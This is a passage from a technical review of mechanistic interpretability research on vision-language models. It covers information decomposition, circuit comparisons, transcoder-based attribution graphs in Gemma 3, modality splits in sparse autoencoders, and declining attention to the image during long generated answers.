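Let $V$ and $L$ be the visual and language representations, $Y$ the answer, and $I$ mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. The four parts are $R$ (redundant), $U_V$ and $U_L$ (unique) and $S$ (synergistic), and they satisfy

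$$I(V;Y) = R + U_V, \qquad I(L;Y) = R + U_L, \qquad I(V,L;Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S$$

This gives three measurable quantities for four unknowns, so a researcher needs another rule to determine $R$. With such a rule, the researcher can use PID to compare layers or stages of training.

In *How Vision Becomes Language*, Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) applied PID to all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B. They used six tasks from GQA, a collection of questions about real photographs, with at least 900 examples per task. The tasks included choosing an object's category, comparing attributes and identifying spatial relations. At each layer, they averaged the states at the visual positions to get $V$ and those at the question positions to get $L$, then compressed both and estimated the four parts of the PID.

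The profile had a similar shape in every task. Vision-unique information was highest at the very start and then declined. Language-unique information rose sharply from about layer 19 and made up roughly 82% of the total at the final layer. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model translates visual evidence into the language representation early and makes its decision in that representation. The amounts varied much more than the shape. The final language-unique share was 48% for choosing a category, where nearly a quarter of the information was redundant, and 97% for questions about an object's attributes.

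The two models' profiles were also very similar. Averaged over tasks, their correlation across layers was 0.98 for both language-unique information and redundancy, 0.96 for vision-unique information and 0.93 for synergy. LLaVA-1.6 processes images at higher resolution, with up to four times as many visual tokens, and was trained on different data. The similarity is decent evidence that these changes did not move the profiles' main turning points.

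It is much weaker evidence of a general mechanism, because both models have the same type of image encoder, the same number of layers and language models from the same family. A correlation also compares only the shapes of two curves. On spatial relations, LLaVA-1.6 ended with 44% more vision-unique information than LLaVA-1.5, yet the correlation for that component was 0.945. More importantly for this question, each PID value describes a whole set of examples. Two photographs in the same task could go through quite different heads, and these curves would not show it.

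The name "language-unique" is also easy to misread, because it describes only where the information is now. That information may have come from the image, since the question positions have had many chances to collect image information by the late layers.

Wu and colleagues tested the idea of translation by blocking the route from image to question in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6. On spatial relations, vision-unique information rose by 18%, as they had predicted, because visual evidence could no longer pass to the question. But language-unique information also rose, by 8%. If it consists mainly of translated visual evidence, it should have fallen once the translation stopped. They attribute the rise to compensation by later layers. It could equally mean that the measure does not track visual evidence, or that the block did not cut the route as intended.

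The percentages deserve little weight, though the broad shape of the curves may well hold under a better estimate. The abstract puts synergy below 2%, but the published final-layer values work out at 2.5–11%. The stated rule sets $R$ to the smaller of $I(V;Y)$ and $I(L;Y)$, which forces one of the two unique parts to be zero, yet both are non-zero for most tasks. The totals run from about 14 to 32 bits, although 20 bits would be enough to distinguish a million answers. Wu and colleagues warn against taking the absolute values literally.

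### The same task through different components

To find out whether a mechanism is shared, a researcher has to identify its parts and look for them again on other inputs. *Same Task, Different Circuits* did this for images and text in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. It posed five tasks in both forms with matching content: counting objects, simple arithmetic, identifying a coloured object by its position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene.

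Here a component is one attention head or one MLP neuron at one position. The researchers ranked components by attribution patching between prompts with different answers. The circuit is the smallest group of top-ranked components that passes a test of faithfulness. In that test, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit and compared three logit differences:

$$F = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{none}}}$$

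LD is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the alternative, measured with only the circuit intact, with no components intact, or with the full model intact. If LD is 5 for the full model, 0 with no components and 4.2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 84%. Text circuits reached the 80% faithfulness threshold with 7% of all components on average, and image circuits with 15%.

The researchers found each circuit on one group of prompts and tested it on another. A single set of components therefore accounted for most of the model's behavior across many different images, which is direct evidence of stability within a task. However, the prompts were very uniform. Every answer was a single word, and the researchers discarded any prompt that did not fit the task's template.

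The circuits for images and text overlapped much less, by 18% on average. The researchers also computed a stricter measure, on which 0% means the circuits overlap as much as random circuits of the same size would, and 100% means they match perfectly. It was near 0% at the positions holding the image or its textual equivalent, 12% at the question, and 38% at the last position.

Components can do similar things even when the circuits overlap little. When the researchers ran text prompts with the image circuit's components at the question positions or the last position, or did the reverse, faithfulness barely fell. It fell sharply when they swapped the components that process the image or text data. So the model seems to handle the question and produce the answer in functionally similar ways, using largely different heads and neurons, but to process image and text data in functionally different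 ways.

Their final experiment supports this. Visual tokens came to resemble the matching text only in later layers, too late for other positions to make much use of them. Copying the later states back into earlier layers closed a third of the accuracy gap between images and text on average, without any training.

The 12% probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. It is measured against a perfect match, but even two circuits found from separate samples of the same image task would not match perfectly, because redundant heads can trade places in the ranking. A fair comparison would also report how closely two such circuits match. The experiment compares pictures with text, so it can't show whether a chart and a street scene share a circuit.

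Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, come closer to that question by comparing visual tasks within Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each task, they replaced each attention head's output with its average and listed the 20 heads whose replacement hurt performance most. The overlap between counting and reasoning-heavy tasks, measured as the number of heads in both lists divided by the number in either, was more than a third, which means they shared ten or more of the 20. Two random lists drawn from the model's 784 heads would share about half a head on average. The lists for counting dots on a white background and counting objects in photographs were also highly similar. The list for recognising colours had very little in common with those for the other tasks.

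Che and colleagues argue that counting is a building block of visual reasoning in general. To support this, they fine-tuned the model on 8,000 synthetic images of dots and polygons. Its accuracy rose from 58.8% to 64.2% on counting in real photographs, and from 54.9% to 56.3% on MMMU, a broad set of exam-style questions with images. Similar training on colours and shapes brought no such gain in reasoning. However, the fine-tuning changed attention weights in every layer, so the result doesn't establish that the shared heads were responsible for the gains.

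A shared head may do different things on different inputs. Che and colleagues translated the outputs of individual heads into vocabulary entries. With several dots, one head in layer 23 mostly gave digits, mixed with Chinese words for "difficult" at higher counts. With a single dot, it gave words like "unnecessary". The translation step is trained, so this result is suggestive at best. If the translations are right, finding the same head in two circuits doesn't show that the circuits work the same way.

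### Where visual information changes hands

The heads seem to vary with the task, but the layers at which visual information moves may vary less. Che and colleagues made 100 pairs of images with the same layout and different numbers of dots, copied states between the images in each pair, and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Before layer 15, copying the visual tokens' states usually flipped the answer. From layer 15 on, the influence of the visual tokens fell sharply and that of the last prompt position grew, peaking at layer 23. The same shift appeared in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B.

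In LLaVA-1.5 the visual tokens also lost their influence, but the last prompt position did not take it over. Che and colleagues suspect that training left this part of LLaVA's circuitry underdeveloped. Consistent with this, the model counted dots correctly only 24% of the time, compared with 76% for Qwen2.5-VL. The 2024 disagreement and the PID study both concern LLaVA, so their findings may not apply to other models.

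In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) describe phases in PaliGemma-3B, a Google model with 18 layers. They measured how similar each visual token was to itself one layer later. The similarity stayed high through layers 1 to 10 and declined from layer 11, and attention to the image peaked near the last layer. They conclude that the model first works on the text and retrieves visual information late.

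To test whether the visual states stay the same across layers, Shanbhag and colleagues copied them from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17. The output hardly changed, with a divergence of 0.20 between the original and new distributions, where 0 means no change. Doing the same with the text states gave 34.23. They treat this as proof that visual representations undergo little or no transformation. Alternatively, the model may already have extracted the relevant visual information by layer 15, so outdated visual states would be harmless however much they differed from the current ones. Che and colleagues' result for Qwen fits this explanation, since copying visual tokens from an example with a different count also stopped mattering in the late layers.

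The phases carry over only partly to other models. In PaliGemma, attention and MLPs contribute about equally to changes in the visual tokens until the final layer, where the MLPs dominate. In Qwen2-VL-2B, attention contributes more until the late layers, where the MLPs again have a large effect. The order is reversed in the 10-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2, where MLPs dominate early. Shanbhag and colleagues also report that visual tokens in Qwen2-VL never attend to text, which they interpret as a structural bias. The attention mask guarantees this result whenever the image comes before the text, so the result is not evidence of what the model has learned.

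Most of these experiments used one prompt, "How many objects are in the image?", and 100 to 200 images, so they are much better suited to comparing models than inputs. One experiment included two tasks, captioning and question answering. Suppressing the 20 heads that attended most to the image reduced the accuracy of PaliGemma's captions from 83% to 66%, as judged by another model, but left its accuracy on questions unchanged at 68%. This suggests that captioning depended on some heads that answering the questions did not require.

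### Stable stages, varying components

Set side by side, these studies place the main change at roughly similar depths. Since they number layers slightly differently, the percentages are approximate.

| Study | Model | Input | What happens | Layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | LLaVA, 32 layers | Factual questions | Question words pass information to the last position | 16–17 | 50–53% |
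| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, 32 layers | Naming objects | Cutting the direct path from the object does most harm | 15–24 | 47–75% |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 and 1.6, 32 layers | Six GQA tasks | Language-unique information begins to surge | 18–19 | 56–59% |
| Che and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL, 28 layers | Counting dots | Influence moves from visual tokens to the last position | 15–22 | 54–79% |
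| Shanbhag and colleagues | PaliGemma, 18 layers | Counting objects | Visual states begin to change faster | 11 onwards | from 61% |

Some of this agreement is unavoidable. Visual information starts at the visual positions and the answer comes out at the last position, so every VLM of this design must move that information at some point. The timing is more informative. Across several tasks and at least two unrelated model families, the move tends to begin a little past halfway, though this is only a loose regularity because the five rows measure different things.

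The evidence that a model processes different inputs in the same stages is mostly compatible with the evidence that its mechanisms vary, because the two describe different levels of the model. The evidence for stable stages comes mainly from averages over layers and positions, while the evidence for variation comes from individual components. A model can move visual information in the same layers every time and still use different heads to count dots and to name a colour.

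Studies disagree about the route visual information takes through the model. Basu and colleagues and Wu and colleagues report that it passes through the question words. Che and colleagues found that copying the states at the question words had a negligible effect on counting in Qwen2.5-VL, which suggests that the information skips them. These claims are at the same level, so sorting them by level doesn't reconcile them. The studies differ in model, task and method, and nobody can yet say which of the three is responsible.

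One experiment could address most of this. A researcher would take one model and combine several kinds of image (photographs, charts, street signs) with several kinds of question (naming, colour, counting, factual recall). For each combination, they would find a circuit on half of the examples and measure its faithfulness on the held-out half, then on every other combination. The score on the held-out half would provide the benchmark missing from the existing overlap figures. They would also run the same knockouts on every combination, cutting first the direct path to the last position, then the path through the question words, then both.

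If the stages are stable but the components vary, the handover should occur in the same layers for every combination, while each circuit should lose much of its faithfulness outside the combination it came from. If one mechanism serves all inputs, the circuits should lose very little faithfulness. If a circuit fails even on the held-out half, that would mean processing differs from one image to the next, and the researcher would need attribution graphs, which trace one input at a time. Repeating the experiment in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL would show whether the disagreement about the route comes from differences between the models or between the questions.

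A much smaller experiment would address the dispute over the summary. Researchers could replace the last 36 visual tokens with average ones before the first layer, then test whether LLaVA depends on those tokens to answer Basu and colleagues' factual questions or Neo and colleagues' object questions.

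## Tracing the computation behind a single answer

Circuit tracing maps how a model reached its answer to one prompt, whereas a circuit found over many prompts lists the components that matter on average. In February 2026, Yang and colleagues adapted circuit tracing from text-only models to Gemma 3 4B. They describe their framework as the first of its kind for VLMs, where Agarwal expected to find no circuits.

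Each trace produces an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one input influence one another and the output. Building a graph takes several steps, most of which leave something out.

### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

An SAE lists the features present in an activation, but it doesn't show how the features at one layer produce the features at the next, because the MLP in between is nonlinear. A transcoder is a sparse network that stands in for the MLP. It reads the MLP's input $x$, and training pushes it to reproduce the MLP's output:

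$$z(x) = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Every feature therefore has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which determines what it adds to the residual stream.

Yang and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of Gemma's 34 layers. Each transcoder has 64 features per dimension of the residual stream, or about 164,000 features, for a total of 5.6 million. They trained on 144,000 passages of text, 144,000 captioned photographs and 72,000 questions about images. Transcoders trained on this mixture had a lower FVU than transcoders trained on text alone, especially in the middle layers. But the researchers scored each kind on its own data, so the comparison doesn't show which would explain a given image better.

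Swapping every MLP for its transcoder gives a replacement model, which only approximates Gemma. The difference at each layer is the error:

$$e(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$$

The graph includes this error as a separate node, so the reader can see how much of an answer the features fail to explain.

### From features to a graph

Even with transcoders, the effect of one feature on another still depends on attention, normalisation and which ReLUs are active. Yang and colleagues freeze these at their values on the prompt. Only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain, so the model becomes linear around that prompt, and each feature's input is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

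The contribution of a source $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top}\,J_{s\to t}\,f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$$

Here $f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}$ is what the source writes, $f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$ is what the target looks for, and the matrix $J_{s\to t}$ describes what the frozen model does to the signal on the way. Adding up the contributions gives the target's value before its ReLU:

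$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Take the red bus again, with invented numbers and a residual stream of only two dimensions. Feature A is active at a visual token on the bus and represents red paint. Feature B is in a later layer at the last position and represents the word "red". The third node is the logit for "red". Between A and B, an attention head copies a quarter of the visual token's content to the last position, so $J$ simply multiplies by 0.25. If A's decoder vector is (1, 2) and B's encoder vector is (2, 0), then

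$$w_{A\to B} = 0.25 \times (1\times 2 + 2\times 0) = 0.5$$

Let A's activation be 4, B's decoder vector (1.5, 0) and the unembedding vector for "red" (1, 0). The rest of the graph follows:

| Edge | Source activation | Virtual weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A → logit for "red" | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| B → logit for "red" | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |

B's only input is 2 from A, so its activation is 2. The logit is 1 + 3 = 4, and three quarters of it passes through B. If Gemma's real logit were 5, an error node would supply the remaining 1.

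### What the frozen parts leave unexplained

Suppose a lorry hides most of the bus in a second photograph, and the attention head copies only 5% of the visual token's content instead of 25%. A's activation is still 4, but the weight from A to B falls to 0.1, B's activation falls to 0.4, and the logit comes to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The first graph would still give a logit of 4. It also has no node for a feature that was inactive on the first photograph, even if a slight change to the picture would activate it. An attribution graph is therefore valid only for inputs close to the one that produced it.

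The graph also treats the 25% attention weight as fixed. Earlier features helped produce the query and key that determine this weight, but the graph omits that computation. This is a serious gap for a VLM, because answering a question about an image depends heavily on which patches the model attends to. If the street contains a red bus and a yellow taxi, the graph can show that "red" came from the patches on the bus, but not why the model attended to those patches instead of the ones on the taxi.

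*DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to the text-to-image model FLUX.1 [schnell], has the same limit. The weight between two features is the same for every input if only MLPs connect them, but it depends on the prompt if the path includes attention, so each graph describes one prompt.

### Pruning, labelling and grouping

A full graph is too large to read, so Yang and colleagues prune it. They consider at most 7,500 features, ranked by estimated influence, and up to ten candidate next tokens that together have at least 95% of the probability. They then add just enough nodes to account for 80% of the total influence, and just enough edges to account for 98%. This usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features. The pruned graph omits some of the influence by design, and error nodes can hide more.

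The researchers then searched 28,000 images and 10,000 passages of text for the examples that activate each feature most strongly, to work out what the features mean. This is fairly easy for text, because the active word and its context are readable. A visual token is harder to interpret because it also carries information from other parts of the picture. To show where that information came from, they multiplied the attention matrices of the encoder's last few layers, which gave a heat map for each visual token. These maps sometimes didn't highlight any relevant region. They also depend only on the encoder's attention, so two different features active at the same token have the same map.

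For a picture of a sea otter, the general collection was not enough to interpret the features well, and running 30 more pictures of sea otters made them much easier to interpret. But if most of the new examples are otters, a feature that responds to wet fur will look like an otter feature, so pictures of wet dogs would be a better test of the label.

Finally, human experts group features that seem to do the same job. The edge between two groups is the sum of the edges between their members, so if one member contributes +3 to a target and another −3, the groups appear unconnected. The finished circuit depends on how the experts group the features, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the human effort makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

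### What the traces of Gemma found

To test a circuit, Yang and colleagues changed the activation of a feature and watched what happened to the output. Setting a feature to a new value $v$ adds the difference, times the feature's decoder vector $d$, to the residual stream:

$$h \leftarrow h + (v - z)\,d$$

In the bus example, switching off B would subtract (3, 0) at the last position. The researchers ran all of these interventions on the replacement model and judged the changes qualitatively, by inspecting the predictions. A successful intervention therefore shows that a feature can affect the answer in an approximation of Gemma, but not how often this works or whether the original model would respond the same way. A low FVU doesn't guarantee that it would, because small errors at 34 layers can add up.

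The clearest intervention used the prompt "This is the planet" with a picture of Mars, then one of Earth. In the Mars run, the researchers suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on the visual features for Earth found in the graph from the Earth run. The later features and the final output changed to ones related to Earth.

This is better evidence than the graph alone, because changing specific features changed the answer. But the researchers suppressed one set of features and activated another at the same time, so the result doesn't show whether the Mars features were necessary. Strong Earth features might also produce "Earth" from a picture of an otter. Inserting Earth features into the otter run, and unrelated features of the same strength into the Mars run, would show whether the patch replaced a step in the computation or overwhelmed it.

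The Mars graph also contained features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture showed neither. Features for planets activated them in the middle and lower layers. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a visual association that is independent of semantics. The path starts at the image, but text also often links planets with spacecraft, so the language model may have learned the association from its large body of training text. Examples that activate a feature can show that it responds to pictures of spacecraft, but not where the model learned the connection.

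In Gemma, features that respond both to a picture of something and to words about it appeared only from about layer 20 of 34. Earlier features mostly responded to one or the other, first to textures and individual digits and then to whole objects. Some high-level features still followed visual similarity. For example, sea otters, seals and beavers activated the same ones. The researchers conclude that Gemma has separate visual and semantic pathways that merge in the later layers.

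The evidence for layer 20 comes from hand-labelled features in a few graphs, since characterising the whole dictionary would have taken too many resources. In an appendix, the researchers suggest that simple concepts may combine much earlier, because the image in the addition example below activated a feature for numbers from 0 to 5 in the lower layers. The tools also worked worst in the early layers. Many of the transcoder features there almost never activated, and the researchers had no good method for identifying low-level patterns such as colours, so they may have failed to recognise shared features.

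**Arithmetic in an image.** When Gemma was shown a picture of an unfinished sum such as 1 + 2, intermediate visual features for "3" became active. Related features responded to groups of three objects and to the area roughly around the 3 on a chart axis. Yang and colleagues infer that Gemma does part of the calculation in visual terms, but in their appendix they suggest that the addition happens in a group of semantic features for mathematical operations in the middle and upper layers. Both accounts could be partly right. They recognise that a feature for "3" might help to compute the sum or might only represent the result. Switching off such result features before the semantic features become active, over many different sums, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

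When Gemma was shown a hand with six fingers and asked to complete "The number of fingers in the image is", it answered 5. The logit for 6 was no higher than for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The graph had no feature for six or for six objects, but a direct path ran from the image to the answer through a visual feature for a hand together with the number five. The model seems to have recognised a hand and given the usual number of fingers.

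That explanation of the error is plausible, but it could mean either that the encoder never passes on that there are six fingers, or that the information reaches the language model and stronger hand features outweigh it. The main text includes both versions, while the appendix favors the first because no feature for six was found. The absence is weak evidence, since the dictionary may lack such a feature or pruning may have removed it. A probe trained to predict the number of fingers from the visual tokens would be more informative, because success on new hands would show that the encoder does pass on the count.

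### A second study of the same model

For *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (May 2026), Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues trained a new set of transcoders for Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders had about 41,000 features per layer, with 64 active at once. The team also trained SAEs of the same size on the MLP outputs, and the two reconstructed those outputs about equally well, with average FVUs of 0.049 and 0.048.

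They used each method to score image patches by their importance for a word in a caption, then removed the ten highest-scoring patches and measured how much the word's probability fell. Removing the transcoder's patches lowered the probability more than removing the SAE's. This check doesn't rely on anyone's label for a feature, so it is a useful addition to Yang and colleagues' interventions. However, the comparison consists of example images, with no average over a test set.

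They also paired pictures with questions that need no picture, such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the highest-scoring patches barely changed the answer, but removing any other patches would have had the same result, since the answer doesn't depend on the image. The graphs are more informative because they showed very few connections between the image and the answer, and a method that credited the image indiscriminately would have drawn more.

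In their most ambitious test, they examined whether the shape of a graph can reveal a hallucination. They traced 150 of Gemma's answers to questions from HaloQuest, a benchmark designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 labeled 100 of the answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. A simple classifier using five properties of each graph, such as path length and how evenly activity was spread over the features, had an AUC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A random baseline scored 0.55 on the same data.

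The differences behind this score are small. Paths spanned an average of 64 tokens in the hallucinated answers and 70 in the correct ones, and the strongest feature had 5.3% and 5.0% of the activity, respectively. The distance between tokens, the most influential property, may partly reflect the length of the question or the position of the word in the answer. Damianos and colleagues call the result preliminary and don't claim that it competes with detectors that examine the output.

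Damianos and colleagues also disagree with Yang and colleagues, who describe their features as largely monosemantic, meaning that each represents a single concept. Damianos and colleagues found that only 4 of 40,960 features in a layer were active for just one distinct token, while about half were active for 21 to 100. Requiring a single token is too strict, because a good bus feature should respond to "bus", "buses" and "coach". But 45 features were active for all 2,413 tokens they checked, and no reasonable definition would make those single concepts. Their dictionary was also a quarter of the size of Yang and colleagues', which may have forced more concepts to share a feature.

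Both studies use Gemma 3 4B, so the second can't show whether the findings hold in other VLMs. Damianos and colleagues suggest studying Qwen-VL and models of at least 27 billion parameters next. Yang and colleagues suspect that Gemma's image encoder and its two-way attention between visual tokens made tracing harder, so another model might be easier to trace.

### What a trace costs

Yang and colleagues did most of their computation on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips.

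| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training transcoders for all 34 layers | About 60 hours on 8 H100s, or 480 GPU-hours |
| Heat maps for 28,000 images | About 2 hours on one H100, and 2 terabytes of storage |
| One graph for a simple question about an image | 20 minutes on one H100 |
| Finding examples for about 1,000 features in one graph | 20 H100-hours |
| Labelling and grouping the features | Human experts, for an unspecified time |

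Training uses the most compute, but it happens only once per model. Damianos and colleagues needed about 7 hours per layer on a single A100, an older chip, or roughly 240 GPU-hours in total for their smaller dictionary. Working out what the features mean is harder to avoid, because it takes about 60 times as much compute as the graph and has to be done again whenever a new graph contains new features. Human labelling adds to this, and the total work grows with every further input and checkpoint.

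Images are the main reason the work takes so many resources. A few hundred words of text can provide hundreds of distinct examples of features at work, but in a bad case, a researcher may learn no more about the features from all 256 tokens of a picture than from a single word.

Some of the work may also be redundant, since Yang and colleagues often saw near-duplicate visual features in the same graph. When each layer has its own transcoder, a concept that several layers work on must be learned again in each one, and it can appear in the graph as a chain of nodes. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting a feature read from one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training these transcoders and building graphs with them. The full version needs 595 decoder matrices instead of 34 for a model with 34 layers, so simpler graphs require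 more resources to train. *CLT-Forge* also cites an attempt to trace attention, which Yang and colleagues froze, through interactions between features.

### Whether the tool separates vision from language

The claim that vision and language stay separate until late in Gemma depends on the features the transcoders found. Research on SAEs suggests caution, because different SAEs can divide the same activations in different ways.

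Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, studied four models, including CLIP and SigLIP, that map a picture and its caption to nearby points in a shared space. They trained several kinds of SAE on the final vectors for about 100,000 pictures and 500,000 captions, and gave each feature a modality score:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\text{average activation on images}}{\text{average activation on images} + \text{average activation on text}}$$

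A feature scores 1 if it responds only to images, 0 if it responds only to text, and 0.5 if it responds equally to both. With standard SAEs, most features scored close to 0 or 1. The dictionary had split into one set of features for images and another for text, even though the vectors came from a shared space.

They then tried an SAE based on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks features one at a time. At each step, it finds the dictionary direction $D_j$ that best matches whatever remains of the vector, and subtracts it:

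$$j = \arg\max_i D_i^\top r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (D_j^\top r)\,D_j$$

Here $r$ starts as the full vector. This method found many features with scores in the middle, which respond to both pictures and text.

An invented example shows how both results can come from the same vectors. Suppose a picture of a zebra is 3 units of "picture" plus 2 units of "zebra", and a caption about a zebra is 3 units of "text" plus 2 units of "zebra", with all three directions at right angles. A standard SAE can learn one feature for "picture of a zebra" and another for "text about a zebra". Each input then needs only one active feature, which suits a method designed to use as few as possible, but the two inputs share no features. If the dictionary instead contains the three basic directions, matching pursuit first removes "picture" or "text", which leaves "zebra" in both inputs. Costa and colleagues suggest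 that something like this explains their result.

Their method also has biases. It assumes that a vector can be decomposed in steps, and they present it as a way to test assumptions about features, not as a better SAE for every purpose. On synthetic data with a known hierarchy of features, the method recovered the true features when related ones overlapped little, while standard SAEs merged specific features with general ones. This is a reason to take the method's shared features seriously, although separating concepts in a hierarchy is a different problem from separating pictures and text.

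Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, also attribute the split partly to training. They prove that if a split dictionary can describe a set of matched pairs, another dictionary exists in which the two halves of every pair share a feature. The proof needs only one more active feature per input, but it allows one new dictionary entry for every pair in the data. It therefore shows that a split is avoidable, but not that a compact shared dictionary exists.

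Their practical remedy is a penalty on matched pairs, where $z$ holds the feature activations for the picture and $w$ those for the caption:

$$L_{\text{gs}} = \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

If each has one active feature with a strength of 1, the penalty is 2 when the features differ and about 1.4 when they are the same. Training with this penalty and random masking produced more shared features in CLIP.

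Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), however, argue in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that the split partly reflects the models themselves. They trained separate SAEs on the image vectors and text vectors of four CLIP-type models, then matched features that tended to be active on the same image-text pairs. The image and text features for baseball pointed about 55 degrees apart, and even the most closely matched features were generally some distance apart. If the directions really differ, an SAE needs two features to reconstruct both accurately, and a penalty that merges them makes the reconstruction worse. But two SAEs trained on identical data can also learn somewhat different directions, so part of the 55 degrees may be noise from training.

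These findings are more compatible than they look. In the zebra example, "picture of a zebra" and "text about a zebra" are 72 degrees apart but contain the same amount of "zebra". Lee and colleagues would find different directions, while Costa and colleagues would find a shared feature. Whether the model keeps the concepts separate depends partly on whether a researcher treats the combination or its parts as the basic unit.

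All three studies used the final vectors of CLIP-type models, so none shows what happens between the layers of Gemma. But Yang and colleagues' transcoders select features the same way a standard SAE does, with a single linear step that keeps the strongest, so they could have the same bias. Training a matching-pursuit transcoder on Gemma's layers would show whether the joint features still begin around layer 20. *LatentLens* gives some reason to expect them earlier, because it found that visual tokens resemble text representations from the middle layers as soon as they enter the language model.

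The choice of dictionary is unlikely to explain all of the separation, though. In *Line of Sight*, people compared the images and the text that activate each feature in LLaVA-NeXT, and the share of features with matching descriptions grew with depth. The same was true of the model's individual neurons, which don't come from any dictionary. The sample was small, around 250 features and neurons across five layers. In another test, adding text-derived directions to the visual tokens steered the model's descriptions no better than adding random directions, while image-derived directions worked well. Wu and colleagues also used no dictionary, and the surge in language-unique information they found in LLaVA begins at nearly the same relative depth as layer 20 in Gemma. That surge doesn't show that pictures and words share a feature, however. The evidence that sharing increases with depth is fairly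 good, but the figure of layer 20 could easily change with a different dictionary.

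## What falling attention to the image means during a long answer

An attribution graph explains one prediction, but a model that reasons about a picture may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers. In *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) measured how attention to the picture changes during generation in eight open models (2 to 38 billion parameters) from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL-3.5 and Molmo2 families. On four benchmarks of questions about images, the share of attention on visual tokens peaked within the first few dozen generated tokens and then declined steadily, while the share on the model's own earlier words kept growing.

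*Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports the same decline in QVQ-72B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and calls it visual forgetting. The name combines two claims, that a model relies less and less on the image as its answer grows and that it loses accuracy as a result. The evidence is much better for the first claim than for the second.

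The decline has at least three possible explanations:

- **Dilution.** Every generated word is one more position to attend to, so the image's share shrinks even if the model's preferences stay the same.
- **Transfer.** The model has already written down what it needs. Once the answer contains "the bus is red", later steps can get the colour from the text.
- **Loss.** The model still needs something from the image and fails to retrieve it.

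More than one of these can be true, because dilution is about why attention falls, while transfer and loss are about the effects of that fall. Dilution could also cause loss, because visual tokens with less total weight contribute less to an attention head's output.

The image's keys and values stay in the cache, so "forgetting" the image can only mean that the model fails to use them. Gemma 3 is a partial exception because most of its layers have a limited attention window.

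### How much of the decline is arithmetic

Let $N$ be the number of visual tokens, $T$ the number of text tokens so far, and $r$ the attention that a typical visual token receives relative to a typical text token. The image's share of attention is

$$\text{share} = \frac{Nr}{Nr + T}$$

Suppose the image takes up 576 tokens, as in LLaVA-1.5, and the question takes up 50. If attention is uniform, $r$ is 1 and the image starts with 576 / 626, or 92%, of the attention. After the model has written 2,000 tokens, the image gets 576 / 2,626, or 22%. Its share has fallen by about three quarters, even though $r$ is still 1.

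*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) uses a measure that takes token counts into account, relative attention per token (RAPT). It divides the average attention per visual token by the average over the whole input:

$$\mathrm{RAPT}_{\text{image}} = \frac{a_{\text{image}}/N}{1/(N+T)}$$

Here $a_{\text{image}}$ is the image's share of attention, and the denominator is the average weight per token, which is $1/(N+T)$ because attention weights sum to 1. A RAPT of 0.6 means visual tokens receive, on average, 60% as much attention as the average token. To use this measure over a long answer, a researcher would include the generated tokens in $T$. In the uniform example, RAPT is then 1 at both the start and the end of the answer.

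However, RAPT removes dilution completely only when attention is uniform across tokens. The lower half of this table repeats the calculation for a model that consistently gives each visual token a fifth of the attention it gives each text token.

| | At the start | After 2,000 generated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal preference ($r = 1$)** | | |
| Image's share | 92% | 22% |
| Image's RAPT | 1.00 | 1.00 |
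| **Preference for text ($r = 0.2$)** | | |
| Image's share | 70% | 5% |
| Image's RAPT | 0.76 | 0.24 |

In the second case, RAPT falls by two thirds while the preference stays the same. At the start, visual tokens make up most of the sequence, so they largely determine the average that RAPT compares them with, but later the text tokens largely determine it. Dividing the image's RAPT by the text's RAPT gives $r$, which is 0.2 throughout.

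This matters in practice because *Seeing but Not Believing* found that image tokens consistently receive less attention per token than text tokens. It measured RAPT across layers, though, not across the steps of a long answer. (Reinforcement learning appears to raise attention to the image in later layers, according to *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026), which uses RAPT, and *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026), which uses another per-token average.)

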